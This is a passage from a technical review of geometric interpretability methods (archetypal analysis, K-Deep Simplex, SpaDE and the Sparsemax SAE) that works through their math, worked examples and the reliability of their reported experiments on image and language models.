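*Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis* (Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2026) applies archetypal analysis to trained image classifiers, one layer at a time. It covers convolutional networks and vision transformers on several classification tasks. The vertices summarize a layer's whole activation space, and an input's weights explain how the layer represents that input. Some earlier methods also explained an input as a mixture of examples, but the user had to supply the examples, whereas archetypal analysis finds its own reference points.

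Their main claims are that the archetypes are robust and independent of the dataset, and that they show intuitively how information changes from layer to layer. Robustness, meaning agreement between runs, is easier to achieve than independence from the dataset, because a good starting procedure and a small K both help.

Independence from the dataset is more surprising, because archetypal analysis builds its vertices from the data. In the example on the line, adding an activation at 9 moves the best vertex from 5 to 9. If archetypes still stay the same across datasets, the network must place the extreme activations from different sets of images in roughly the same positions. That would be a finding about how networks organise their layers, and it is the claim most worth replicating elsewhere.

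*The Polytopal Neural Network* (Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as confirming that stable archetypes exist in trained networks. The two papers share four authors, so the citation adds no independent support. Stable archetypes also may not represent the activations faithfully. A layer could have the same ten corners in every run while most of the variation between activations lies in directions that those corners do not span. Measuring reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's loss would test for that.

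### Outliers and missing corners

Archetypal analysis is sensitive to outliers because it minimises squared error and tends to place vertices at the edge of the data. If an activation at 50 is added to the original six, the two best vertices are 0 and 50. The activation at 5 then has 90% of its weight on the first vertex and 10% on the outlier. K-means would also give the outlier its own centre, but it would describe the original six activations using only a centre at 2.5. Robust versions of archetypal analysis reduce the influence of points with large errors. Other researchers use the sensitivity to outliers to detect anomalies.

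The opposite problem arises when a true corner is missing from the data. If every chemical sample had contained at least 10% of each alcohol, the pure alcohols would have lain outside the hull, and even the best archetypes would have been mixtures. The same could happen in a network if one concept never occurs without another. Mørup and Hansen let the entries of each recipe sum to slightly more or less than one, so that a vertex can move outside the hull, but someone has to decide how far it can move.

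A hull also has no holes. Earlier work found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and a hull around them would include the empty middle. The weights would not show that no day lies there. Wang, Flynn and colleagues (2014) make this objection in *Representing Data by a Mixture of Activated Simplices* and propose a different method. They scale every data point to length one, allow vertices of length one or less, and describe each point by the nearest face of the hull. Many small simplices then approximate a curved surface. In one experiment, the method used about 3,000 faces to describe the data, and about 30 of them gave a comparable error.

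### Cost and the number of vertices

Step 1 of the algorithm solves an optimisation problem for every activation in every round. According to *The Polytopal Neural Network*, the time needed for an exact solution grows with up to the cube of K, and adjusting two weights at a time reduces this to the square. For a dictionary of 24,576 atoms, the square is about 604 million and the cube about 15 trillion, while an SAE of that size on GPT-2 Small needs about 19 million multiplications to compute its scores. The gap is large, although the square and cube describe growth rates rather than exact counts, and solvers that track only the non-zero weights can do much better.

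Memory is also a problem, because A has one entry for every pair of activation and vertex. With the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, even 100 vertices would mean 800 billion entries. One solution is a coreset, a small weighted sample on which the fitted model's error is provably close to its error on the full data. Mair and Brefeld (2019), in *Coresets for Archetypal Analysis*, construct one in two passes over the data. Their guarantee relies on the fact that the best k-means error is never lower than the best archetypal error for the same K, since cluster centres are valid archetypes.

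In practice, the number of vertices is small. *The Polytopal Neural Network* uses between 3 and 256, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* fits AAnets with 2 to 7 vertices to groups of atoms from an SAE with 16,384 atoms. In the classical method, K vertices span at most K − 1 dimensions, so ten archetypes confine all reconstructions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations to at most nine dimensions. PCA with nine components, after subtracting the mean, always has an error at least as low as that of ten archetypes.

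Adding vertices helps, but the number needed grows quickly when concepts occur independently. Suppose three concepts can each be present or absent, and each adds its own direction to the activation. The eight combinations form the corners of a box. An SAE needs only three atoms to rebuild them all, while archetypal analysis needs eight vertices, because no corner of a box is an average of other points in it. Ten such concepts would need 1,024 vertices. Free vertices, which can lie outside the data, avoid this growth. If the three directions are the axes and each concept adds a length of one, vertices at (0, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) enclose the whole box, but the last three lie well outside it, where there are no activations.

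## How can an encoder describe an activation by its nearest vertices?

Archetypal analysis describes every activation by the same few extreme points, most of which may be far from it. K-Deep Simplex places many vertices throughout the data and describes each activation as a weighted average of vertices close to it. The weights must lie in the simplex, but training can put the vertices anywhere.

Tasissa and colleagues achieve this with a *locality penalty*, which multiplies each weight by the squared distance between the activation and the vertex, and adds up the results. For an activation x, vertices v₁ to v_K and weights w₁ to w_K, the method minimises

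½‖x − x̂‖² + γ(w₁‖x − v₁‖² + … + w_K‖x − v_K‖²)

where x̂ is the weighted average of the vertices and γ is the strength of the penalty. The L1 penalty is the same for every code in the simplex. The locality penalty falls when weight moves from a distant vertex to a nearby one.

The locality penalty can promote sparsity on the simplex even though it is linear in the weights and therefore convex. This is consistent with the result of Li and colleagues that no convex penalty can promote sparsity there, because their result concerns penalties that depend only on how the weight is spread. The locality penalty also depends on which vertices have the weight, and that changes from one activation to the next.

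One can split the penalty into two parts:

w₁‖x − v₁‖² + … + w_K‖x − v_K‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² + (w₁‖v₁ − x̂‖² + … + w_K‖v_K − x̂‖²)

The first part is the squared error again, and the second measures how widely the active vertices are spread around the reconstruction. If several codes reconstruct an activation exactly, the one with the most tightly grouped vertices has the lowest penalty.

### Which code wins?

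Take the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) again, and add a fourth vertex. The activation (1, 2) then has an exact code that uses the triangle and another that uses the fourth vertex in place of (4, 0). Which of them has the lower penalty depends on where the fourth vertex is:

| Fourth vertex | Penalty with the triangle | Penalty with the fourth vertex |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 7 | 5 |
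| (4, 4) | 7 | 7 |
| (5, 5) | 7 | 9 |

The circle through the triangle's corners explains the pattern. Its centre is (2, 2) and its radius is 2.83, so (3, 3) lies inside it, (4, 4) on it and (5, 5) outside. For any exact code and any point c, the penalty equals

w₁‖v₁ − c‖² + … + w_K‖v_K − c‖² − ‖x − c‖²

If c is the centre of the circle, the squared distance from c to each corner of the triangle is 8, so the triangle's code has a penalty of 8 − 1 = 7. Giving weight to a vertex outside the circle raises the penalty, and giving weight to one inside lowers it.

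A *Delaunay triangulation* applies this rule everywhere. It divides the convex hull of the vertices into triangles (or, in d dimensions, simplices with d + 1 corners) so that no vertex lies inside the circle or sphere through the corners of any one of them. Tasissa and colleagues prove that if an activation is inside one of these simplices, the exact code with the lowest locality penalty uses all of that simplex's corners and no other vertices. A large dictionary can allow many exact codes for the same activation, and the penalty determines which one is used.

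The theorem makes several demands:

- The vertices are already known and stay fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.
- Every activation lies inside the hull and the code rebuilds it exactly. The objective used in training allows some error in exchange for nearer vertices.
- No d + 2 vertices lie on the same sphere. The square with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) breaks this rule, and all its exact codes for (1, 2) have a penalty of 7.

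Random noise in the learned vertices would normally satisfy the last requirement. The second is harder to meet for neural activations, because a dictionary of practical size is unlikely to reconstruct them exactly.

The theorem guarantees only limited sparsity. A Delaunay code still has d + 1 non-zero weights, or 769 for GPT-2 Small, and it does not always have the lowest possible L0. For example, with a fourth vertex at (3, 3), the activation (1, 3) is a weighted average of just two vertices, (4, 0) and (0, 4), and that code has a penalty of 6. The Delaunay code uses three vertices but has a penalty of 4, because the penalty depends on how near the vertices are, not on how many are used.

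Codes can be much sparser when the data lie near a low-dimensional curve or surface, the case Tasissa and colleagues have in mind. In one of their experiments, the data form a noisy circle in the plane and the learned vertices spread out around it, so each data point can be encoded using only nearby vertices. The hull of the vertices still includes the empty middle, as it does in archetypal analysis, but the locality penalty is high for codes that combine vertices from opposite sides of the circle.

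A separate theorem shows that if noise moves an activation within the same Delaunay simplex, its weights change by at most a constant times the distance it moves. The constant depends on the shape of the simplex and is large for thin ones. For example, in the simplex with vertices (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.1), moving from (2, 0) to (2, 0.1) changes the weights from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0, 0 and 1. Tasissa and colleagues leave the case where an activation moves into another simplex for future work.

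### Learning the vertices

For a fixed set of weights, exactly one choice of vertices minimises the objective if γ is positive and every vertex has some weight. The formula for these vertices implies that, as γ grows, each one approaches the weighted average of the activations that use it. So the locality penalty pulls vertices into the data, whereas in archetypal analysis the reconstruction error pulls them outwards.

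The earlier example of six activations from 0 to 5 shows the tension between the two. The archetypal vertices at 0 and 5 give no error but a total locality penalty of 20, while the k-means centres at 1 and 4 give a squared error of 4 and a penalty of 4. The K-Deep Simplex objective is 20γ for the archetypal solution and 2 + 4γ for the k-means solution, so the k-means solution is better when γ exceeds 0.125. Other solutions may be better than both, but γ determines which of the two methods K-Deep Simplex resembles more.

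The encoder carries out an optimisation for each activation:

1. Start with all weights at zero.
2. Adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the objective fastest.
3. Replace the result with the nearest point of the simplex, which is what sparsemax computes.
4. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Tasissa and colleagues add momentum to speed this up. They also *unroll* the procedure, treating each round as one layer of a network, with the dictionary as the parameters of every layer. The decoder uses the same dictionary to compute the weighted average. Training adjusts the dictionary by backpropagation through all the rounds. Each round multiplies by the dictionary twice, so ten rounds need about 20 times as many multiplications as the single pass of an SAE's encoder.

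They apply the method to images and synthetic points, and measure how well the codes support clustering. On about 35,000 images of five handwritten digits, with 500 vertices, most codes use five vertices or fewer. Clustering with these codes is 98.6% accurate, compared with 88.7% for k-means and 97.5% for a method that uses every data point as a vertex. On a hyperspectral image of farmland, accuracy is 88.1% with the codes, 77.4% with k-means and 84.7% with the method that uses every data point. The authors report these results themselves, and none of the experiments involves neural network activations.

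### SpaDE: one step instead of many

SpaDE, short for "sparsemax distance encoder", brings the idea to neural activations. Hindupur and colleagues replace the repeated optimisation with a single step. Each entry of the code has a *prototype*, a point p₁ to p_K in activation space, and the encoder computes

w = sparsemax(−λ‖x − p₁‖², …, −λ‖x − p_K‖²)

Here λ is the learned multiplier that controls how sparse the codes are. As in K-Deep Simplex, the constraint applies to the weights but not to the atoms.

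SpaDE's formula gives the weights in the simplex that minimise

w₁‖x − p₁‖² + … + w_K‖x − p_K‖² + (w₁² + … + w_K²)/(2λ)

The first part is the locality penalty, and the last term spreads the weight over several prototypes. There is no term for reconstruction error, so SpaDE's encoder finds nearby prototypes without measuring whether their average resembles the activation. That resemblance depends on how training arranges the prototypes and atoms.

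In the triangle, the activation (1, 2) is equally far from (0, 0) and (0, 4). With prototypes at the corners, SpaDE therefore gives these two corners the same weight for every value of λ, whereas the exact code gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.5. If the decoder also used the corners as its atoms, no value of λ would reconstruct the activation exactly.

### Are the atoms the same points as the prototypes?

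Hindupur and colleagues initialise SpaDE's decoder as the transpose of its encoder and then train both freely, so the atoms can move away from the prototypes. This helps reconstruction. Suppose there are two prototypes on a line, at 0 and 4, and λ is 0.125. An activation at 1 or below has all its weight on the first prototype, an activation at 3 or above has all its weight on the second, and the weights change linearly in between. If the atoms were also at 0 and 4, SpaDE would reconstruct an activation at 1 as 0, but with atoms at 1 and 3 it reconstructs everything between 1 and 3 exactly.

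The drawback is that each weight indicates how close the activation is to an encoder prototype, but the reconstruction uses the weights to average different points, the decoder's atoms. This also affects the locality penalty, which Hindupur and colleagues keep from K-Deep Simplex in the training loss. They write in a footnote that the penalty makes the dictionary atoms stick to the data, but their formula contains only the distances to the encoder's prototypes, so it doesn't directly hold the atoms in place. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which trains SpaDE on a transformer that plays the board game Othello, appears to apply the penalty to the decoder's atoms instead. Results from the two versions may differ for that reason alone.

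### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues arrived at SpaDE by viewing ReLU, TopK and sparsemax as projections, meaning that each function moves the scores to the nearest point of some set. JumpReLU fits this view slightly less neatly because it is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function projects onto codes made of zeros and ones.

SAE training then has two levels. The outer level is ordinary dictionary learning, and the inner level is the projection, which limits the codes the outer level can use. An SAE may miss a good sparse code because its encoder cannot produce it.

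The projection also determines the *receptive field* of each entry, meaning the region of activation space in which the entry is active:

| Encoder | Receptive field of one entry | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | several pyramids that meet at one point | those that differ in direction and need similar numbers of entries |
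| SpaDE | several polytopes (solids with flat faces) around the prototype | those that differ in distance from the prototypes |

In SpaDE, an entry is active if the squared distance from the activation to its prototype is less than the average for all active prototypes plus 1/(λk), where k is the number of active prototypes. Other prototypes can bound the region where an entry is active on every side, so that the entry responds to one cluster in the middle of many. Where no other prototype bounds the region, it extends indefinitely. For example, with prototypes at 0 and 4, an activation at −100 has all its weight on the prototype at 0. Because the weights always sum to one, they cannot show that an activation resembles none of the prototypes.

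The authors present distances as more flexible than the linear scores of ordinary SAEs, but a short calculation suggests that the distances contribute less than sparsemax does:

−λ‖x − pᵢ‖² = −λ‖x‖² + 2λ(pᵢ·x) − λ‖pᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every prototype, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the output of sparsemax. The remaining terms form a linear score with an offset, so a linear encoder with freely learned offsets, followed by sparsemax, can produce every code that SpaDE can. Using distances ties each offset to the prototype's length, which gives the prototype a definite location and may make training easier. Hindupur and colleagues compare SpaDE only with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the distances from that of sparsemax.

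### Two-dimensional clusters

The first of their four experiments uses six round clusters in the plane, spaced at equal angles around the origin. Their centres alternate between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. Each SAE has 128 entries, and the researchers train each type at a range of sparsity levels.

On the outer cluster examined, the best ReLU and JumpReLU entries have an F1 score of 1, but on the inner cluster no entry from either scores above 0.5. TopK does somewhat poorly on both clusters, while SpaDE's best entries score 1 on both.

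An entry has an F1 score of 0.5 if it responds to the whole target cluster and two others, since its precision is then 1/3 and its recall is 1. A half-plane whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction midway between an inner cluster and the outer cluster next to it can contain those two and exclude the other four, which gives an F1 score of about 0.67. The cap of 0.5 is therefore a result of what these SAEs learned. The geometric limit is somewhat higher, though no single half-plane can match SpaDE's perfect score.

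A ReLU SAE may still represent the inner cluster with several entries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show that several half-spaces can jointly isolate a concept if the concept's convex hull contains no other data. In their experiment with a surrounded cluster, the best single ReLU entry had an F1 score of 0.405, and requiring seven entries to be active at once raised the score to 0.887. For TopK, using three entries instead of one raised the score from 0.441 to 0.958. They did not test SpaDE.

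So the first experiment supports only the claim that ReLU SAEs fail to give each such concept its own entry, not that they fail to find these concepts. This is still a problem, because someone who labels entries one at a time would not notice the combination. In the experiment, ReLU entries did activate for the inner cluster as well as for its neighbours, although Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) write in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, a blog post about the work, that an entry never activates for a concept that its geometry doesn't fit.

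The post also argues that plots of reconstruction error against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs. The first experiment supports this. According to the paper's appendix, all four types ended with similar errors despite their very different F1 scores. With dense codes, TopK had the lowest error because it used just two entries as axes for the whole plane, but neither axis corresponds to a cluster. SpaDE had far fewer dead entries (entries that are never active) than the others at every level of sparsity.

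### Clusters with different numbers of dimensions

The second experiment tests whether SAEs with 512 entries use more of them for clusters that vary in more dimensions. The five clusters lie in a 128-dimensional space, vary in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and all have the same total variance.

TopK cannot adjust its L0 to each cluster, because k is fixed. Its error for a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, this required a k of 8, the next value the researchers tried after 4. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE all adjusted their L0 to the cluster, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all clusters and settings.

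With one setting, SpaDE's average L0 for each cluster almost equalled the cluster's dimension. This is roughly what geometry predicts, since a convex combination needs d + 1 vertices to reach a typical point in d dimensions. The simplex constraint did not make the codes especially sparse, since the code for the largest cluster had well over a hundred non-zero weights.

SpaDE's clearest advantage is over TopK's fixed quota of active entries per input. BatchTopK already relaxes that quota, but Hindupur and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. SpaDE's advantage over ReLU and JumpReLU is smaller, because their entries responded to several clusters only when the codes were dense. SpaDE's entries responded to only one cluster whether the codes were dense or sparse.

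### A transformer trained on a grammar

The third experiment uses a trained network, a very small two-layer transformer. The researchers trained it on sentences they generated from an artificial grammar with English word order, then trained SAEs with 256 entries on its 128-dimensional activations. The concepts are parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs.

SpaDE's best entries had an F1 score of 1 for the parts of speech. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their best score for each part of speech came at a different level of sparsity. TopK needed different values of k for different parts of speech to bring the error below 5% of the variance. In all the SAEs except SpaDE, some pairs of entries for different parts of speech tended to be active together.

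Hindupur and colleagues searched over settings for each of the other methods and reported those with the best F1 scores, but for SpaDE they reused the penalty strength from the synthetic clusters. SpaDE's lead is therefore unlikely to come from more careful tuning.

SpaDE's codes also distinguished a word's position in the sentence more than the other SAEs' codes did. This could be useful information or an early sign of over-specialisation, where one concept breaks up into many narrow ones. In the first experiment, SpaDE's codes split one of the six clusters in two. The authors warn that concepts can split like this when the codes are too sparse. Scores for the best few entries are a poor measure of over-specialisation because they leave out the many entries that each cover only a small part of a concept. For example, the top score is still 1 if a noun detector exists alongside twenty detectors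 for nouns in particular positions.

### DINOv2 and photographs

DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. The fourth experiment uses its activations on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes with about 1,500 images each. Each image produces 261 tokens, most of which are patches. Each SAE has 200 entries.

SpaDE's best entries had the highest F1 scores for all ten classes, with a perfect 1 for four of them (tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump). In SpaDE, a few specific pairs of entries tended to be active together, whereas such overlap was widespread in the other SAEs. Maps of the image regions behind individual entries showed recognisable parts, including the fins of fish, the windows of churches and the ears and snouts of dogs.

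The DINOv2 experiment is the only one of the four on a large pretrained model, and its dictionary is unusually small. The base version of DINOv2 has 768-dimensional activations, so 200 vertices can span at most 199 of those dimensions. The other three SAEs were just as small, so the comparison is fair, but it reveals little about how SpaDE behaves with more atoms than dimensions. *From States to Dynamics* uses 8,192 entries for 512-dimensional activations, so a larger dictionary is at least practical on a small model. Hindupur and colleagues report neither the reconstruction error nor L0 for DINOv2, so SpaDE's higher F1 scores may have come with worse reconstruction or denser codes.

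The F1 scores also don't measure how well an entry detects the parts shown in the maps. An entry for fins is active on only a few patches of a tench photograph. If every patch counts as "tench", that entry has low recall and a poor score, however well it detects fins. To get a perfect score, it would also have to respond to the water in the background and the hands of the person holding the fish. If the test uses only one token per image, the score doesn't measure how the entry responds to individual patches. In both cases, class labels favor entries for whole classes, and the evidence for the more interesting entries for parts is visual inspection.

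Zhang and colleagues tested ReLU and TopK on the same ten classes, using a later model, DINOv3, and on the five star ratings of customer reviews. For 13 of these 15 concepts, the best ReLU score came from a combination of entries. But for 12 of the 15, the best score across both ReLU and TopK came from a single TopK entry. In TopK, as in SpaDE, whether an entry is active depends on the scores of the others. This fits the calculation above, in which SpaDE's flexibility came from comparing scores and not from the distances.

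None of the four experiments is a causal test. A causal test would change an activation and observe the effect on the network, for instance by removing one vertex from the mixture and checking whether DINOv2 still treated the photograph as a tench. An entry can match a class perfectly because the class is easy to decode from the activation, even if later layers don't use that information. The experiments therefore support claims about how well single entries match labels, but leave open whether those entries are faithful to the network's behaviour.

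### Concepts that occur together

In all four experiments the concepts exclude one another. A point belongs to one cluster, a word has one part of speech and a photograph has one class. Hindupur and colleagues list this as a limitation. Mutually exclusive concepts suit SpaDE well because an activation close to one prototype is usually far from the others.

Suppose instead that two concepts occur independently. One adds (4, 0) to the activation and the other adds (0, 4), so the activations are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), all equally common. A ReLU entry that is active when the first coordinate exceeds 2 detects the first concept with an F1 score of 1. If SpaDE has a prototype at each of the four points and λ is 0.125, each activation has all its weight on its own prototype. The first concept then activates one entry when it occurs alone and a different one when it occurs with the second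 concept, so each of these entries detects the first concept with a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67.

SpaDE can represent this case correctly with prototypes at (4, 2), (0, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 0). The first prototype is then active exactly when the first concept is present, and the second exactly when it is absent. The third and fourth do the same for the second concept. With suitable atoms, the reconstruction is also exact. But every activation has a locality penalty of 4, compared with zero when the prototypes are at the four activations themselves. The penalty therefore favours one entry for each combination of concepts, which would make the number of vertices grow rapidly with the number of independent concepts, as it does in archetypal analysis.

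## What happens when the encoder is attention over the dictionary?

SpaDE uses prototypes to determine the weights and then uses those weights to combine atoms, but the prototypes and atoms can drift apart during training. The Sparsemax SAE, which Wang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, computes both prototypes and atoms from a single matrix of concept vectors. It uses attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer. Attention compares a *query* vector with a set of *key* vectors, turns the similarities into weights, and outputs the weighted average of the corresponding *value* vectors.

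In the Sparsemax SAE the activation x provides the query, and the concept vectors c₁ to c_K provide the keys and values:

1. Multiply x by a learned matrix to get the query q.
2. Multiply each concept vector cᵢ by a second learned matrix to get its key kᵢ, and by a third to get its value vᵢ.
3. Compute the score sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of dimensions of the activation.
4. Turn the scores into weights with sparsemax.
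5. Output x̂ = w₁v₁ + … + w_Kv_K.

Sparsemax returns weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so x̂ is a convex combination of the value vectors. The constraint applies only to the weights, and the vertices are the value vectors, not the concept vectors.

Training minimises only reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty and, unlike in K-Deep Simplex and SpaDE, no locality penalty. So nothing specifically pulls the vertices towards the data, and two codes that reconstruct an activation equally well have the same loss, even if one uses nearer vertices.

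### What the scores depend on

Steps 1 to 3 amount to a linear encoder without an offset. Each score is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction, so making an activation four times as long makes its scores four times as large. With sparsemax, larger scores tend to leave fewer vertices active.

The number of active concepts therefore depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. Wang and colleagues say the number adapts to the complexity of the input, and give the example of a complex image with six active concepts and a simple one with two. Differences in length could produce the same pattern. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) scales every activation to length one before encoding it, which would rule out this explanation, but Wang and colleagues describe no such step.

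The missing offset also makes the codes depend on where the origin is, although barycentric coordinates don't depend on it. Suppose the value vectors are the corners of the earlier triangle, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The activation (0, 0) is a vertex, but its query is zero, so all three scores are zero and each vertex gets a third of the weight. The reconstruction is therefore (1.33, 1.33), whatever the three matrices are. If the activations and value vectors are shifted together so that the triangle's centre is at the origin, the same encoder can return the exact weights for every point of the triangle. The design should therefore work best on centred activations.

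### Reconstructing GPT-2's activations

The text experiments use GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues train each SAE on layer 8 activations from a billion tokens of OpenWebText, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 concepts. The set-up follows *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). The baselines are TopK, BatchTopK, ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE uses one encoder to select the active entries and another to set their sizes.

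With 3,072 concepts, the Sparsemax SAE has a normalised error of 0.005 on OpenWebText, compared with 0.014 for TopK. It also has the lowest error at the other three dictionary sizes, and at all four on a second dataset, WikiText-103. The sizes of the errors are harder to make sense of:

| Concepts | Error, Sparsemax | Error, TopK | Loss figure, Sparsemax | Loss figure, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
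| 3,072 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.209 |
| 6,144 | 0.038 | 0.059 | −1.516 | −1.778 |
| 12,288 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.306 |
| 24,576 | 0.039 | 0.055 | −0.395 | −1.261 |

Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 concepts makes the Sparsemax SAE's error more than seven times as large. Doubling it again brings the error back down, and a third doubling raises it again. A larger dictionary can contain every vertex of a smaller one, so the best achievable error cannot rise with size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that the squared error of SAEs on the same layer, with an L0 of 42 to 44, fell steadily from 1.89 to 1.33 over the same four sizes. In Wang and colleagues' results, TopK's error jumps at the same sizes as the Sparsemax SAE's, and so does BatchTopK's on WikiText-103. The cause is therefore probably something the methods share, such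 as the training or evaluation code. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but a single figure like 0.005 is hard to rely on.

TopK and BatchTopK have k fixed at 32, while the Sparsemax SAE can use as many concepts per token as its scores allow. Wang and colleagues don't report how many it uses on text, in either the main paper or the supplement, so its lower error may come partly from denser codes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that raising BatchTopK's L0 from 32 to 128 on GPT-2 Small reduced the unexplained variance from 10% to 7% with 3,072 atoms and from 9% to 5% with 6,144. Four times as many active atoms thus reduced the error by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. The Sparsemax SAE's advantage over TopK with 3,072 concepts is a factor of 2.8, so density could explain all of it only if the Sparsemax SAE used well over 128 active concepts per token. Bussmann and colleagues avoided this problem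 by testing k at 16, 32 and 64 and tuning JumpReLU's penalty to match each value.

### Which way does the loss change?

Wang and colleagues call their second measure "CE degradation" (CE is cross-entropy). Most of the values are negative, which by the name should mean that the loss fell. The ReLU SAE with 3,072 concepts scores −4.709, but the loss cannot have fallen that far, because *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a loss of 3.12 for unmodified GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, and cross-entropy cannot go below zero.

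So the negative numbers presumably mean that the loss went up. The positive ones would then mean that replacing an activation with an imperfect copy improved the model's predictions, by 0.209 for TopK and only 0.031 for the Sparsemax SAE, which would make TopK the better method in that row. Such an improvement is unlikely, especially as the same TopK SAE scores −0.898 on WikiText-103.

If the signs are ignored, the Sparsemax SAE is closest to zero at every size on WikiText-103 and at three of the four sizes on OpenWebText. At the fourth size, 6,144 concepts, JumpReLU (−1.300) and Gated (−1.422) are both closer. Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim lower degradation across all datasets and dictionary sizes. A change of 1.5 is also large in itself, because it divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 4.5.

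The ReLU baseline is weaker than it should be. A rise of 4.7 would bring the loss to about 2.5 times its normal value, so this SAE barely preserves the model's behaviour, and outperforming it is not much of an achievement.

### Classifying images from a few concepts

The image experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image encoder, ViT-B/16, divides each picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and adds one token that summarises the whole picture. The dictionary has 49,152 concepts, 64 for each of the 768 activation dimensions, and the SAEs train on ImageNet photographs.

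The test comes from Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. It works as follows:

1. Run labelled training images through the SAE and find the n concepts that are active most often for each class.
2. For a test image, set every other entry of the code to zero.
3. Replace the activation with the reconstruction from the remaining entries and run the rest of CLIP.
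4. Choose the class whose text description is closest to CLIP's output.

This test is causal, unlike the F1 scores for SpaDE. The Sparsemax SAE has the best average over 11 datasets for n = 1, 5, 10 and 50. With one concept per class, it reaches 21.7% accuracy on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, compared with 7.6% for the best baseline. In some cases a baseline is more accurate. On pictures of pets, TopK reaches 79.6% with 50 concepts, compared with 77.4% for the Sparsemax SAE. On satellite images, Gated reaches 39.8% with ten concepts, compared with 34.1% for the Sparsemax SAE.

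Both papers call the classification "zero-shot", which describes CLIP because it needs no training on the classes, but the concepts are chosen using labels. Step 2 presumably uses the test image's true class to pick the right n concepts, in which case the mask contains information about the correct answer. This would explain why TopK's accuracy on ImageNet is oddly higher with only 50 concepts (56.1%) than with all of them (48.0%). Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to noise removal, which is also possible. All the methods benefit from the labels, so comparing them can still be informative, but the accuracies do not show how well the concepts would classify unlabelled images.

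A test with a single concept may also favor simplex-constrained dictionaries, because a vertex near the data can approximate a whole activation, whereas an SAE atom normally represents only one aspect of it.

The results on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, have a more basic problem. Wang and colleagues give unmodified CLIP an accuracy of 32.4%, while Lim and colleagues measured over 92% on each half of the classes with the same image encoder. Splitting the classes makes the task easier, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of about 60 percentage points.

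### Is it the attention or the sparsemax?

The Sparsemax SAE differs from a ReLU SAE in two ways, and an ablation on ImageNet tests each change alone. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Design | 1 concept | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 3.12 | 15.83 | 22.17 | 34.87 | 63.67 |
| Attention with ReLU | 3.86 | 16.85 | 24.08 | 36.33 | 63.94 |
| Ordinary encoder with sparsemax | 7.91 | 29.87 | 39.73 | 55.32 | 64.74 |
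| Attention with sparsemax | 10.93 | 33.47 | 42.13 | 59.95 | 65.09 |

Most of the gain comes from sparsemax. With one concept, it adds 4.8 points to the ReLU SAE, and attention adds 3.0 more. With ten concepts, sparsemax adds 17.6 points and attention adds 2.4 more. Attention without sparsemax adds less than two points in every column. The simplex constraint on the weights therefore matters more here than the shared concept matrix.

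The ablation does not fully isolate the constraint's effect, because replacing ReLU with sparsemax probably also changes how many concepts are active. Other ways of controlling that number, such as TopK and BatchTopK, also help. With 50 concepts, BatchTopK reaches 58.5% on ImageNet, more than the ordinary encoder with sparsemax and only 1.5 points less than the full design.

The ReLU baseline looks sound in this experiment. With all concepts in use, the ReLU SAE of Wang and colleagues keeps about 95% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the same share as Lim and colleagues' SAE. It does so even though its sparsity penalty, 0.001, is more than ten times the 0.00008 that Lim and colleagues used. In their trials on a larger CLIP model, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut L0 from 29 to 6.

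The ordinary encoder with sparsemax is also close to the design missing from the SpaDE experiments, which tested sparsemax only with distances. Wang and colleagues cite the SpaDE paper but do not use SpaDE as a baseline, so these results don't show whether distances or attention work better.

### An average of 24 concepts

On ImageNet, the Sparsemax SAE uses 24 concepts per sample on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that this number can guide the choice of k for other SAEs. To test it, they retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24 and compared them with the k = 32 versions on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes:

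| SAE | 1 concept | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 32 | 8.64 | 21.74 | 30.21 | 57.89 | 54.96 |
| TopK, k = 24 | 0.99 | 24.42 | 42.88 | 66.80 | 47.67 |
| BatchTopK, k = 32 | 6.46 | 37.86 | 48.99 | 68.37 | 75.44 |
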